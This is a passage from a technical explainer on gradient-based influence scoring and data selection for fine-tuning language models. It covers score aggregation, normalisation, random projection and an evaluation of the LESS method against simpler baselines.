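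The claim in the reply's title depends more on how Vitel and Chhabra combined scores. The usual method averages scores over layers and validation examples, so a few very large scores can dominate the result and opposite scores can cancel. They tried two alternatives. One ranks the training examples separately for each layer and validation example, then adds up the ranks. The other gives $k$ points to the lowest-scoring training example, $k-1$ to the next and so on down to zero, then removes the examples with the most points. On Mistral, TracIn scores from the classification head ranked in the twelfth tier of all configurations with the mean, the ninth with summed ranks and the first with points. On RoBERTa, using points moved the head from the tenth tier to the second.

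Averaging may therefore cause much of the last layer's weakness, since the same gradients gave good results once no single score could dominate. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of averaging, because both alternatives also ignore validation examples that the model gets wrong. Points also don't always help, since they made cosine scores worse on Mistral.

The tasks in the two papers also differ. Yeh and colleagues looked for the training examples that influenced a single prediction, whereas Vitel and Chhabra looked for examples that hurt performance on a whole validation set. A further test with generated text judged scores by whether they ranked training instructions of the same kind as the query above the rest. In models with 28 and 32 layers, the best layers were generally between the 20th and the 24th. Early layers did poorly, and results usually dropped again in the last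 layers. No layer is best for every model and task, so a developer who needs to leave some layers out should test the choice on queries with known answers.

### Why short texts have long gradients

The loss on a completion, the part of a fine-tuning example that the model learns to produce, is usually the average of its token losses, so the gradient is the average of the token gradients. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that the norm of this average gradient falls steeply as completions get longer, and so does the norm of the corresponding Adam update.

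They suggest a simple model of the cause. Suppose each token's gradient is the sum of a part $\mu$ that the whole completion shares, such as its topic, and independent noise with average squared length $\sigma^2$. For a completion of $m$ tokens, the expected squared length of the gradient is

$$\lVert \mu \rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}.$$

If $\mu$ has length 1 and $\sigma$ is 10, a one-token completion has a gradient of length about 10, and a 100-token completion has one of length about 1.4. The noise adds nothing on average to the dot product with the query, but it spreads the scores of short completions widely, and selecting the top 5% takes examples from the upper end of that spread. Xia and colleagues doubt that real token noise is independent, since the words in a text are related, so the formula explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

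LESS, which selects fine-tuning data for a target task, uses the cosine for this reason. Xia and colleagues compared it with the dot product by training Llama-2-7B on the data each selected. The targets were MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects), TydiQA (questions about passages in several languages) and BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks). Each cell gives the test score, followed by the average length in tokens of the selected data.

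| Target task | Random selection | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 (105 tokens) | 47.3 (11 tokens) | 50.2 (15 tokens) |
| TydiQA | 52.7 (105 tokens) | 52.3 (20 tokens) | 56.2 (44 tokens) |
| BBH | 38.9 (105 tokens) | 37.4 (19 tokens) | 41.5 (101 tokens) |

With the dot product, two of the three scores fell below those of random selection. The cosine improved all three, and the length of the texts it selected varied with the task. For BBH, whose target answers include worked reasoning, the cosine selected texts about five times as long as those the dot product chose. For MMLU, whose answers are single letters, it still selected very short texts. The cosine removes the advantage of having a large gradient, but short texts can still score highly if their gradients point in a similar direction to the target's.

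Xia and colleagues don't regard the length effect as an error in the influence formula, because one training step on a short completion may really change the model more. They conclude that selecting individual tokens would be ideal, since only some tokens in a completion help with the target, but that this takes too much computation for a large model.

### When a few tokens dominate

Dividing a passage's gradient by its norm doesn't stop one token with a large gradient from dominating its direction. Suppose nine tokens of a passage each have the gradient (1, 0) and a tenth has (0, 50). Their average is (0.9, 5), which points mostly in the tenth token's direction. A query with the gradient (1, 0) has the same gradient as nine of the ten tokens, yet its cosine similarity with the passage's gradient is only 0.18.

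Liu and Yang (2024), in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, met this problem while looking for the source of leaked personal details. Whatever the query, the existing methods kept returning training texts that contained tokens with large gradients. When Liu and Yang retrained models without such texts, the parameters sometimes changed very little or not at all. Their adjusted influence function scales every token's gradient to unit length before adding them up, then scales the sum:

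$$\text{score}(z, q) = \nabla L(q) \cdot \frac{u}{\lVert u \rVert}, \qquad u = \sum_{j} \frac{\nabla \ell(z_j)}{\lVert \nabla \ell(z_j) \rVert},$$

where $\ell(z_j)$ is the loss on token $j$. In the example above, $u$ is (9, 1), and its cosine with the query is 0.99.

To test the method, Liu and Yang fine-tuned models on biographies of people they had invented, each with a date of birth, an email address, a phone number and a home address. When a model correctly answered a question about one of these people, the method had to rank that person's biography first.

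| Score | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | Qwen1.5 (1.8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 5.6% | 1.5% |
| Cosine of whole texts | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Every token at unit length | 94.1% | 68.1% |
| Every token, then the sum, at unit length | 95.6% | 78.8% |

For every correct answer that Liu and Yang checked by retraining, the biography was also the text whose removal had the largest effect, which supports the answer key. The task is also easy because the biographies contain the answers word for word, so a text search would find them. In a harder version, the model had to work out a birthday from the name of a festival. On the same GPT-2 model, the adjusted score found the expected text for 50% of these queries, compared with 5.7% for the cosine. The answer key for this version is doubtful, though, because the retraining results matched it only about 13% of the time.

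In a third test, on 100 passages of ordinary Chinese text, the large gradients occurred mainly at the first few tokens of a passage, where the model has little context. The cosine had been matching passages by these opening tokens, so it worked about as well as the adjusted score when the query included them. When the query started 64 tokens in, accuracy fell for every method except the adjusted score.

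### What unit length discards

Unlike the dot product, the cosine doesn't estimate a change in loss. If the model has already learned an example almost perfectly, a step on it changes very little, but its cosine can be as high as that of an example from which the model could still learn a lot. When a gradient is close to zero, its direction may also be mostly noise, and scaling it to unit length gives that noise full weight. Scaling each token's gradient separately has the same risk for every token the model already predicts well.

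Normalisation also changes how much each checkpoint contributes to the total score. At a single checkpoint, dividing by the length of the query's gradient cannot alter the ranking, because every training example's score is divided by the same number. The division can alter the ranking when scores are summed over checkpoints, because a checkpoint where all gradients were long no longer outweighs the others.

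Cosine similarity can't measure self-influence, because the cosine of any gradient with itself is 1. Every example would get the same score, so the search for mislabelled data described above would fail. The dot product is better suited to measuring how much an example changed the model, while cosine similarity is useful for finding examples whose gradients point in a similar direction to the query's.

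### Random projection

Even with the right layers and scaling, the gradients are too large to store. Random projection replaces a gradient of $P$ entries with a vector of $d$ entries, where $d$ is far smaller. To compute each new entry, the software gives every entry of the gradient a random plus or minus sign and adds up the results. It uses the same signs for every gradient, so the short vectors remain comparable.

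The gradients (3, 4) and (1.5, 2) from the first section have a dot product of 12.5. Adding each gradient's entries with the signs (+, +) gives 7 and 3.5, whose product is 24.5. The signs (+, −) give −1 and −0.5, whose product is 0.5. The average of the two products is 12.5, the true value. One random entry gives a poor estimate, but the average over thousands comes close.

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma states how many entries are enough. To preserve all the distances among $n$ vectors to within a proportion $\varepsilon$, with high probability, $d$ needs to be on the order of

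$$\frac{\log n}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The required projection length does not depend on the original gradient size $P$, so a larger model does not need a longer projection. Doubling the number of examples adds little to the required length, but halving the error requires four times as many entries. For two unit-length gradients nearly at right angles, the typical error in the cosine is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ with $d$ entries, or 0.011 with the 8,192 entries that LESS uses. That error is small enough to tell a cosine of 0.3 from one of 0.1, but too large to reliably rank two examples with cosines of 0.050 and 0.045.

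Compressing the gradients greatly reduces the storage they need. Xia and colleagues scored about 270,000 examples at four checkpoints, which makes 1.08 million gradients. The table assumes two bytes per number and a model with 7 billion parameters.

| What is stored | Numbers per gradient | One gradient | All 1.08 million gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 7 billion | 14 GB | 15,000 TB |
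| Gradient of the LoRA matrices only | 135 million | 270 MB | 292 TB |
| LoRA gradient after projection | 8,192 | 16 KB | 17.7 GB |

The last figure matches the storage that Xia and colleagues report. Using LoRA also limits which layers are compared, because their version adds trainable matrices only to the model's attention layers. Projection saves storage and speeds up comparisons, but every gradient still has to be computed before it can be compressed.

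Shorter projections gave somewhat worse results. The average score over the three target tasks rose gradually from 48.4 with 1,024 entries to 49.7 with 8,192, compared with 46.0 for random selection. Xia and colleagues ran each size only once, so the small increases from one size to the next could be due to chance.

### Selecting layers instead of projecting

A projection preserves the whole gradient, including its misleading parts. In the master's thesis *Select or Project?* at the University of Vienna, Hinterleitner (2025) asked whether it is better to keep only a few well-chosen parts. Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) published the results as a paper under the same title.

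They divided a model of 1.2 billion parameters into 113 components, such as the matrices inside each attention layer. Another model paraphrased 988 of the first model's fine-tuning examples, and each paraphrase served as a query. The task was to pick out the original from five candidates with similar wording, using cosine similarity. An algorithm built a subset by repeatedly adding the component that most improved accuracy. This takes little compute because the dot product for any subset is the sum of the dot products for its components, which the algorithm needs to compute only once.

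With paraphrased queries, the full gradient found the original 99.3% of the time, and a subset with under 5% of the parameters found it 99.8% of the time, a gain of about five queries. In a harder version, where the model wrote its own answer to each paraphrased prompt, the full gradient found the original only 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing, while the best small subset reached about 36%. The subset also beat random projection in both versions. With paraphrased queries, a projection to 1% of the original size reproduced the full gradient's similarity scores almost perfectly, so it shared the full gradient's weaknesses.

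The size of the advantage is uncertain because the algorithm chose its components by their accuracy on the same queries used to calculate the final results. The answer key for the harder version also assumes that a newly written answer was influenced most by the training example with the same prompt, but other examples may have influenced it more. In that version, the first and last layers did best and the middle ones worst, the reverse of what Vitel and Chhabra found on generated text.

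Hinterleitner and colleagues report that selection took about 4 hours of computing and the projections more than 900. Much of the difference arose because full gradients, at 4.7 GB each, were too large to store, so the researchers had to recompute them for the projections. They estimate that the projections would have taken about 300 hours with stored gradients. Selected gradients also take a lot of storage, since 5% of a full gradient is still about 235 MB, roughly 14,000 times the size of a projected gradient in LESS. Selection works well for comparing a query with a handful of candidates, if queries with known answers are available to guide the choice of components. A reusable index of hundreds of thousands of examples still needs projection, which can be applied after choosing layers, as in LESS.

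## How LESS selects data for instruction tuning

Instruction tuning teaches a model that can already continue text to carry out requests, by fine-tuning it on pairs of instructions and responses. Large public collections of these pairs exist, but most of the pairs may do little to improve a model meant for one task, such as answering questions about a passage. LESS uses a few examples of the target task to select the pairs that should help.

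Xia and colleagues used a pool of about 270,000 examples from four collections. FLAN V2 and CoT supplied 100,000 each, mostly adapted from older language-processing datasets. The CoT answers include written-out reasoning. People wrote the rest from scratch for Open Assistant (about 56,000) and Dolly (15,000). The target sets were much smaller, with 285 examples for MMLU (five for each of 57 subjects), 69 for BBH (three for each of 23 tasks) and 9 for TydiQA (one per language).

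The procedure has five steps:

1. Train LoRA matrices on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs, saving the parameters and Adam's running averages after each epoch.
2. At each of the four checkpoints, compute the update that Adam would make for every candidate in the pool, project it to 8,192 numbers and store it.
3. At each checkpoint, compute the gradients of the target examples, project them in the same way and average them within each subtask, such as an MMLU subject.
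4. Score each candidate against each subtask by cosine, summed over the checkpoints, and keep its highest subtask score.
5. Train the final model on the 5% of candidates with the highest scores.

### Why LESS needs a warm-up run

TracInCP calculates scores from the checkpoints of a completed training run. A developer who is still choosing the data has only the starting model. The calculation is then circular, because the developer needs the scores to select the data but can't compute them without checkpoints from training on that data.

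Xia and colleagues avoid this circularity with the short run in step 1, which they call warm-up training. They use its checkpoints in place of those from the final run. With 13,500 examples and a batch size of 128, an epoch takes about 105 steps, and the whole warm-up takes about 420. The warm-up doesn't train on the other 95% of the pool, so for those candidates a LESS score estimates the effect a training step would have at each checkpoint.

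Like TracInCP, LESS weights each checkpoint by its learning rate, but it uses the average rate over the epoch. If the rate falls linearly to zero over four epochs, the weights are in the ratio 7:5:3:1, so the first checkpoint supplies 44% of the total weight and the last 6%. Xia and colleagues use the average so that a candidate cannot rank higher merely because it would appear early in an epoch, when the rate is higher.

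### The Adam update

The warm-up also supplies the optimizer state that LESS uses to account for Adam. TracIn's dot product assumes plain gradient descent, which moves the parameters directly against the training example's gradient. Adam moves them differently, so LESS replaces that gradient with the step Adam would take. It leaves the query's gradient unchanged, because that gradient measures how the loss responds to a change in the parameters, whichever optimizer made the change.

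Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter: $m$, the average of recent gradients, often called momentum, and $v$, the average of their squares. For a candidate $z$ with gradient $g$, it updates both averages and divides one by the square root of the other:

$$m' = \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\, g, \qquad v' = \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\, g^2, \qquad \Gamma(z) = \frac{m'}{\sqrt{v' + \epsilon}}.$$

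All the operations apply to each entry separately, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. (Adam also multiplies the averages by correction factors that depend on the step number, but these are the same for every candidate, so they have practically no effect on a cosine.) The division shrinks the step for parameters whose gradients are usually large and enlarges it for those whose gradients are usually small. Two examples whose gradients agree mainly on parameters with small gradients can therefore score higher with Adam than with raw gradients.

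Splitting $m'$ into its two parts shows how much of the update belongs to the candidate:

$$\Gamma(z) = \frac{\beta_1 m}{\sqrt{v'+\epsilon}} + \frac{(1-\beta_1)\, g}{\sqrt{v'+\epsilon}}.$$

The numerator of the first term, $\beta_1 m$, depends only on the warm-up run, so it is the same for every candidate. The denominator depends on the candidate, but usually only slightly. With Adam's standard settings, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the candidate's gradient has a weight of 10% in $m'$, and its square has a weight of 0.1% in $v'$.

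The shared term would add nearly the same amount to every score in a dot product with the query's gradient, so it would barely change the ranking. It can matter more in a cosine, because it also affects the length and direction of the update. Suppose $m$ is (1, 0), the query's gradient is (1, 1), and $v'$ is (1, 1) for every candidate.

| Candidate's gradient | Cosine of gradient with query | Adam update | Cosine of update with query |
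|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.71 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.78 |
| (0, −1) | −0.71 | (0.9, −0.1) | 0.62 |
| (0, 10) | 0.71 | (0.9, 1) | 1.00 |
| (0, −10) | −0.71 | (0.9, −1) | −0.05 |

The second candidate's own gradient opposes the query's, yet its score is 0.62 because momentum makes up most of its update. The fourth candidate's gradient points in the same direction as the second's but is ten times as long, and its score is close to zero. Gradient length therefore still affects the ranking, even though the cosine is supposed to remove its effect. Candidates with short gradients, usually those with long responses, all score close to what the momentum alone would score.

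The size of this effect depends on how large $m$ is compared with a single example's gradient, and averaging over batches of 128 makes $m$ smaller. For MMLU, Xia and colleagues found no candidates with negative scores. This could be because the momentum happened to point in the target's direction, or because the gradients of all instruction data share a direction.

*SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), a later selection method, omits the momentum. It estimates the average squared gradients once, during a warm-up, and divides every candidate's gradient by the same square roots, so the score depends only on the candidate's own gradient. The paper acknowledges that this fixed rescaling does not reproduce Adam's full path, in which the momentum and the average squared gradients both keep changing.

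### The gradient store

The division by $\sqrt{v'}$ must come before the random projection, because Adam scales each parameter's update separately and the projection mixes the parameters together. The software therefore computes each candidate's whole LoRA update, projects it, and discards the original. The projected updates for the whole pool occupy the 17.7 GB calculated in the previous section.

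The stored updates don't depend on the target task, so a developer can reuse them to select data for a new one. The developer computes gradients for the new task's few examples at the same four checkpoints, applies the same projection and compares the results with the stored updates.

### From scores to a training set

Let $\bar g_{j,i}$ be the average gradient of the target examples in subtask $j$ at checkpoint $i$, and $\bar\eta_i$ the average learning rate in that epoch. A candidate's final score is

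$$\text{score}(z) = \max_j \sum_{i=1}^{4} \bar\eta_i \cos\big(\bar g_{j,i},\, \Gamma(z, \theta_i)\big).$$

LESS compares gradients by cosine similarity because the dot product favoured short responses. However, it doesn't scale the target gradients to the same length before averaging them, so target examples with larger gradients have more influence on their subtask's average.

Ranking candidates by their maximum score across subtasks favors those that closely match a single subtask. A candidate that scores 0.30 for one MMLU subject and zero for the other 56 ranks above a candidate that scores 0.20 for all 57. This suits a test of distinct skills, but it doesn't guarantee each subtask a share of the selection. If the best candidates for law score lower than thousands of candidates for mathematics, the selected data may contain nothing chosen for law. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026),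 in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, found that the maximum rule often did worse than selecting the closest candidates to each target example in turn, when both methods used the same LESS gradients.

LESS also scores each candidate independently of the others, so a duplicate of a high-scoring example scores just as high as the original. Xia and colleagues list this among the method's limitations. They also point out that the score is meant to favor examples that reduce loss on the target examples, and that in instruction tuning a lower loss doesn't always lead to better answers.

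### What selection costs

For Llama-2-7B, Xia and colleagues report that the warm-up took 6 hours on a single A100 graphics processor, computing the candidates' gradients took 48 hours, and scoring and selection took less than a minute. Training on the selected 5% for four epochs should take about as long as the warm-up, so the total for one target task is about 60 hours. At the same rate, training on the whole pool would take about 120 hours. These estimates are consistent with Princeton's post *Using LESS Data to Tune Models* (2024), which reports that selecting and training took less time than training on all the data.

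The saving in computation depends on the number of target tasks. With LESS, each new task needs another final training run, while one run on the whole pool produces a single model for all of them. By these estimates, the two approaches take the same amount of computation at 11 tasks. Measurements in *Let the Target Select for Itself* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) show that little of the computation for selection comes from the tasks themselves. With a model of 3 billion parameters, LESS took about 46 processor-hours to prepare each pool and only 0.15 more for each target task.

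When the selected set is small, selection can take far more computation than training. In *LESSER*, Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026) selected between 1,000 and 10,000 examples from a pool of 197,196. Computing the LESS gradients accounted for 97% to 99.7% of the arithmetic in selection and fine-tuning combined. To save computation, *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026) reuses stored gradients from an earlier checkpoint in places where LESS would compute new ones.

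### The original results

Xia and colleagues tested LESS on three models released in 2023. The table gives average scores out of 100, with the score of the model without instruction tuning ("untrained") for comparison.

| Model | Target task | Untrained | Random 5% | LESS 5% | Full pool | LESS minus full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | MMLU | 45.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.6 | −1.4 |
| | TydiQA | 46.4 | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 | +2.2 |
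| | BBH | 38.3 | 38.9 | 41.5 | 43.2 | −1.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | MMLU | 55.3 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.5 | −0.5 |
| | TydiQA | 53.1 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 54.3 | +0.3 |
| | BBH | 46.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 50.8 | −0.2 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 62.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.4 | +1.4 |
| | TydiQA | 49.6 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 57.7 | +2.6 |
| | BBH | 54.9 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 53.0 | +3.0 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine comparisons. Xia and colleagues report a gain of 2 to 5 points, but in four of the nine comparisons it was below 2. For Llama-2-13B on MMLU it was 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.7 across three runs.

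LESS's best-known claim is that training on 5% of the data often works better than training on all of it. LESS scored higher than the full pool in five of the nine comparisons, so "often" is fair. Three of those wins are on TydiQA, including a lead of 0.3 points that is no larger than the standard deviation. The other two are for Mistral on MMLU and BBH, where training on the full pool made the model worse. On BBH, a random 5% also beat the full pool, by 1.5 points, which is half of LESS's lead. On MMLU, the model trained on LESS's selection still scored lower than it had before fine-tuning. Part of LESS's advantage with Mistral therefore came from doing less fine-tuning on a mixed pool, regardless of how the data was selected.

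The full pool outperformed the 5% selected by LESS most clearly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training on the full pool scored 30.5, compared with 21.0 for the selected 5% and 17.0 for a random 5%. Xia and colleagues explain that the CoT collection contains many examples close to GSM8K, so discarding 95% of the pool also discards useful data. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, LESS scored 48.0 and the full pool 44.0.

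Models trained on the small sets also took fewer training steps, because every run lasted four epochs. That is about 420 steps on 5% of the pool and about 8,500 on all of it. Xia and colleagues tried more epochs on the small sets and saw no improvement, so the shorter training probably did not hurt LESS's results. For every method, they chose which epoch's model to test using the same target examples that had guided the selection, and TydiQA has only nine. They found no sign that this changed the comparisons between methods.

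Of the selection methods tested on Llama-2-7B that need less computation than LESS, BM25 performed best, but LESS beat it by 2.6 points on MMLU, 3.5 on TydiQA and 1.7 on BBH. Two other methods, one comparing short word sequences and the other comparing the model's internal representations, scored below random selection on all three tasks.

A developer could also skip the pool and train on the target examples directly. On TydiQA, training Llama-2-7B on the nine target examples gave 52.8, about the same as training on 13,500 random examples from the pool. LESS reached 56.2, so the model learned something from the selected data that it did not learn from the target examples alone. But on MMLU with Llama-2-13B, training on the target examples gave 54.8, slightly more than the 54.0 from LESS.

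### Which parts of the method matter

Xia and colleagues changed one or more parts of LESS at a time and trained Llama-2-7B on the 5% that each version selected.

| Version | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 | 46.0 |
| No warm-up, raw gradients | 46.7 | 52.1 | 39.8 | 46.2 |
| Warm-up on 5%, one checkpoint | 48.2 | 54.9 | 40.2 | 47.8 |
| Warm-up on 5%, four checkpoints (the default) | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 | 49.3 |
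| Warm-up on 25%, four checkpoints | 51.3 | 57.0 | 41.5 | 49.9 |
| Warm-up on the whole pool, Adam updates | 51.6 | 57.9 | 41.9 | 50.5 |
| Warm-up on the whole pool, raw gradients | 50.9 | 58.1 | 40.0 | 49.7 |
| Warm-up on the whole pool, signs of gradients | 49.7 | 54.8 | 39.0 | 47.8 |

Without a warm-up, LESS was hardly better than chance. Gradients from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a version already tuned on other instructions, did no better, with an average of 46.2. Xia and colleagues conclude that the warm-up is crucial and that the model needs to adapt to the particular pool.

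The version without a warm-up also uses one set of parameters instead of four, and raw gradients instead of Adam updates because Adam's averages from pretraining were not available. With the warm-up in place, going from four checkpoints to one lowered scores by 1.5 points, about half of the 3.1-point gap between the default and no warm-up. In the whole-pool versions, replacing Adam updates with raw gradients lowered scores by 0.8 points. Adapting the model to the pool may therefore account for closer to one point than three, although subtracting results from different set-ups gives only a rough estimate.

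Zhang and colleagues give further reason to doubt that a warm-up is necessary. Their method, LESSER, uses only the base model's output-layer gradient, which requires no backpropagation through the rest of the network. Across four models, five tasks and three sizes of selected set, the absolute difference between its scores and those of LESS averaged 1.3 points. The two methods chose largely different examples, but the batches they chose pushed the model in related directions. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, this compares two complete procedures, so it can't show how adding a warm-up to LESSER or removing it from LESS would affect the results.

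The content of the warm-up data also matters. Yang and colleagues ran LESS with six different sets of warm-up data, keeping the pool, the target examples and the scoring rule the same. The 500 top-ranked candidates overlapped by 42% for a typical pair of runs and by 7% for the least similar pair. After training on the selected data, TydiQA scores ranged from 57.35 to 62.57. Xia and colleagues had also used a different random warm-up set for each of their three runs, and their TydiQA scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 with Llama-2-7B and 2.4 with Mistral. A single LESS run can therefore give a misleading idea of how well the method works for a given model and pool.

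A longer warm-up helped a little, but it uses more of the computation that selection was supposed to save. Warming up on the whole pool for four epochs is itself a full training run.

The correction for Adam, which Xia and colleagues present as a main contribution, made a modest difference. With a warm-up on the whole pool, selection with Adam updates averaged 50.5 and selection with raw gradients averaged 49.7, though raw gradients were slightly ahead on TydiQA. These results have no standard deviations, and the 0.8-point gap is not much larger than the variation between runs of the default version. This version of LESS beat random selection by 4.5 points, and raw gradients alone accounted for 3.7 of them. The evidence that the correction improves data selection is weaker than the theoretical case for it, which is sound because models tuned with Adam did better than models tuned with plain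 gradient descent (46.9 against 44.0 on a random quarter of the pool) and developers will keep using Adam.

Keeping only the signs of the gradients did clearly worse. The average fell to 47.8, the same as using a single checkpoint after the small warm-up. Adam's first update does consist of signs, because both averages then contain only the current gradient, and dividing each entry by its own absolute value leaves 1 or −1. Earlier work suggested that fine-tuning is short enough for this to remain a good approximation, but it evidently wasn't good enough for selecting data.

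### Selecting with one model and training another

If a small model can choose data for a larger one, calculating the gradients takes less compute. Xia and colleagues reason that this should work when the dot products between examples' gradients are roughly the same in both models, since the two would then rank the candidates similarly. They trained the other two models on the data that Llama-2-7B had selected.

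| Model trained | Target task | Random 5% | Selected by Llama-2-7B | Selected by the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | MMLU | 53.4 | 54.6 | 54.0 |
| | TydiQA | 53.0 | 57.5 | 54.6 |
| | BBH | 47.0 | 49.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 60.0 | 60.6 | 61.8 |
| | TydiQA | 56.9 | 61.7 | 60.3 |
| | BBH | 54.5 | 56.0 | 56.0 |

Training on data selected with another model's gradients gave better results than training on randomly selected data in all six cases, and better results than training on the full pool in five. The models did about as well with this data as with data selected using their own gradients, and on TydiQA both did better. This is convenient for developers, but it doesn't fit the theory well, because a model's own gradients should be the best guide to what will help it. Each result comes from only three runs, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

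Transfer from the Pythia models was less reliable. Xia and colleagues used three small Pythia models to select data for TydiQA, then trained larger Pythia models and Llama-2-7B on the selected data, once each.

| Model trained | Random 5% | Selected by Pythia-14M | Selected by Pythia-410M | Selected by Pythia-1B | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 27.2 | 27.2 | 28.0 | 30.9 | 35.5 |
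| Pythia-12B | 14.9 | 17.7 | 19.4 | 32.6 | 33.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 52.7 | 48.7 | 53.0 | 51.7 | 54.0 |

Data selected by Pythia-1B helped both larger Pythia models. Data selected by the 14-million-parameter model, which itself scores zero on TydiQA, helped Pythia-6.9B little. Pythia-12B scored lower after tuning on randomly selected data than the 17.4 it scored without tuning, so its large gain over random selection may partly reflect an unlucky random sample.

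For Llama-2-7B, two of the three Pythia selections did worse than random selection, and the third did 0.3 points better. Xia and colleagues conclude that transfer is hard to predict, particularly between models of very different ability. Transfer doesn't require a shared model family, since Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B come from different developers. A developer who wants to save money by selecting with a small model would also have to train the large one on a random set of the same size to find out whether the selection had helped.

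## Whether LESS beats random selection and cheaper methods

LESS beat random selection throughout its original paper. In later tests with other data pools and models, it sometimes scored below random selection, and methods that need far less computation sometimes matched or beat it.

### Comparing hidden states instead of gradients

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran LESS on a pool of 200,000 examples. For each of seven tasks, they selected 10,000 examples and trained Llama-2-7B on them for two epochs. RDS+ performed best of the methods they tested. It compares texts by their hidden states, the vectors a model computes for each token while predicting the next one. RDS+ averages the last layer's vectors over the whole text, giving later tokens more weight because their vectors also reflect the text before them. It then ranks candidates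 by cosine similarity to the target examples, and needs no warm-up or gradients.

| Target task | Random | Random, balanced by source | LESS | RDS+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.8 | 45.4 | 46.7 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K | 17.2 | 16.6 | 21.5 | 20.9 |
| BBH | 41.5 | 40.7 | 41.8 | 42.7 |
| TydiQA | 52.7 | 50.7 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 27.0 | 27.9 | 19.6 | 31.8 |
| SQuAD (questions about passages) | 83.5 | 80.6 | 84.7 | 88.2 |
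| AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 18.4 | 33.2 | 37.9 | 42.3 |
| Average | 40.9 | 42.2 | 44.2 | 46.4 |

LESS beat plain random selection on six of the seven tasks, but the averages depend heavily on single tasks. Without AlpacaEval, LESS's average lead over plain random selection shrinks from about 3 points to 0.7. Without the programming test, which has only 148 problems, RDS+ leads LESS by about half a point instead of 2.2. Each LESS and RDS+ score also comes from a single run.

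The original LESS paper found that selecting examples by the last token's hidden state did worse than random selection. When Ivison and colleagues also used only the last token, the method scored 45.4 on average, still above LESS, so the better averaging in RDS+ can't explain the reversal. They had also changed the data pool and the rule for choosing examples.

With the full pool of 5.8 million examples, RDS+ rose to 50.5, while random selection stayed near 41. Ivison and colleagues did not run LESS on this pool because computing the gradients was beyond their budget. RDS+ is not always a good choice at this scale. In *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026), it fell about 0.7 points short of training on the full pool of 2 million examples, while a refined hidden-state method selected 70,000 of them and beat the full pool by 0.7 points.

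### Random selection from very large pools

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) report the most negative results for LESS in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*. This Xia is not the one who led the work on LESS. The team selected 10,000 examples from each of two large pools, trained two models on them and averaged the scores on five benchmarks. For comparison, they drew five random samples from each pool.

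| Pool | Model | Five random draws | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 (about 1 million) | Qwen2-7B | 57.0 to 59.3 | 55.5 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 51.6 to 54.0 | 50.8 |
| WildChat (about 440,000) | Qwen2-7B | 58.5 to 59.6 | 53.8 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 52.8 to 54.4 | 53.5 |

LESS scored below the worst random draw in three of the four settings. Its largest shortfall, with Qwen2 on WildChat, came mostly from its school mathematics score. That shortfall disappeared when Xia, Yu and colleagues selected 50,000 examples instead.

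In this test, however, Xia, Yu and colleagues gave LESS 1,000 random examples from the pool itself instead of examples of a target task. LESS therefore selected data to help with the pool as a whole, which a random sample already represents. The results are good evidence against using LESS as a general quality filter, but weak evidence about its value for a specific task.

Scores also varied between random draws, so a single random sample is a poor baseline. On OpenHermes, the best and worst draws differed by more than 2 points for both models, a difference as large as many of the gains reported for selection methods.

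Xia, Yu and colleagues tested a much simpler method, which groups similar examples into clusters and selects the longest texts from each. It scored higher than LESS in all four settings. With Llama-3, it scored 56.2 on OpenHermes and 55.5 on WildChat, higher than any of the random selections, but its scores with Qwen2 were within the range of scores from random selection.

### Separating the gradients from the selection rule

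LESS combines a way of comparing examples with a rule for choosing among them, and either could cause a poor result. Nayak and colleagues tested the two separately. They selected between 500 and 10,000 examples from a pool of about 198,000 for five target tasks, and trained mainly Llama-2-7B.

To test the gradients, they sorted the pool by similarity to the target examples, divided it into ten groups and trained a separate model on 500 examples from each group. Similarity between LESS gradients predicted the loss on the target examples, which rose steadily from the most similar group to the least similar. Similarity based on hidden states or a separate text-embedding model predicted the loss poorly.

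A lower loss did not always lead to better answers. In the most similar group, the text-embedding model's selections beat those of LESS on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher loss on the target examples.

With larger selections, LESS gradients gave the best scores on BBH, TydiQA and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and RDS+ was best on GSM8K. Ivison and colleagues had found RDS+ ahead of LESS on BBH and behind it on GSM8K, using the same base model and a similar pool, so small differences between the two methods on these tasks are not reliable. LESS was clearly ahead on TydiQA in both studies.

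The ranking of methods also depended on the pool of training examples. When Nayak and colleagues switched to 200,000 examples from a newer collection, Dolci Instruct, hidden states and text embeddings often matched or beat LESS on BBH, GSM8K and programming. LESS kept its lead on TydiQA across every model they tried. In some cases none of the selection methods helped. For example, Qwen3-4B did better on MMLU-Pro without any instruction tuning.

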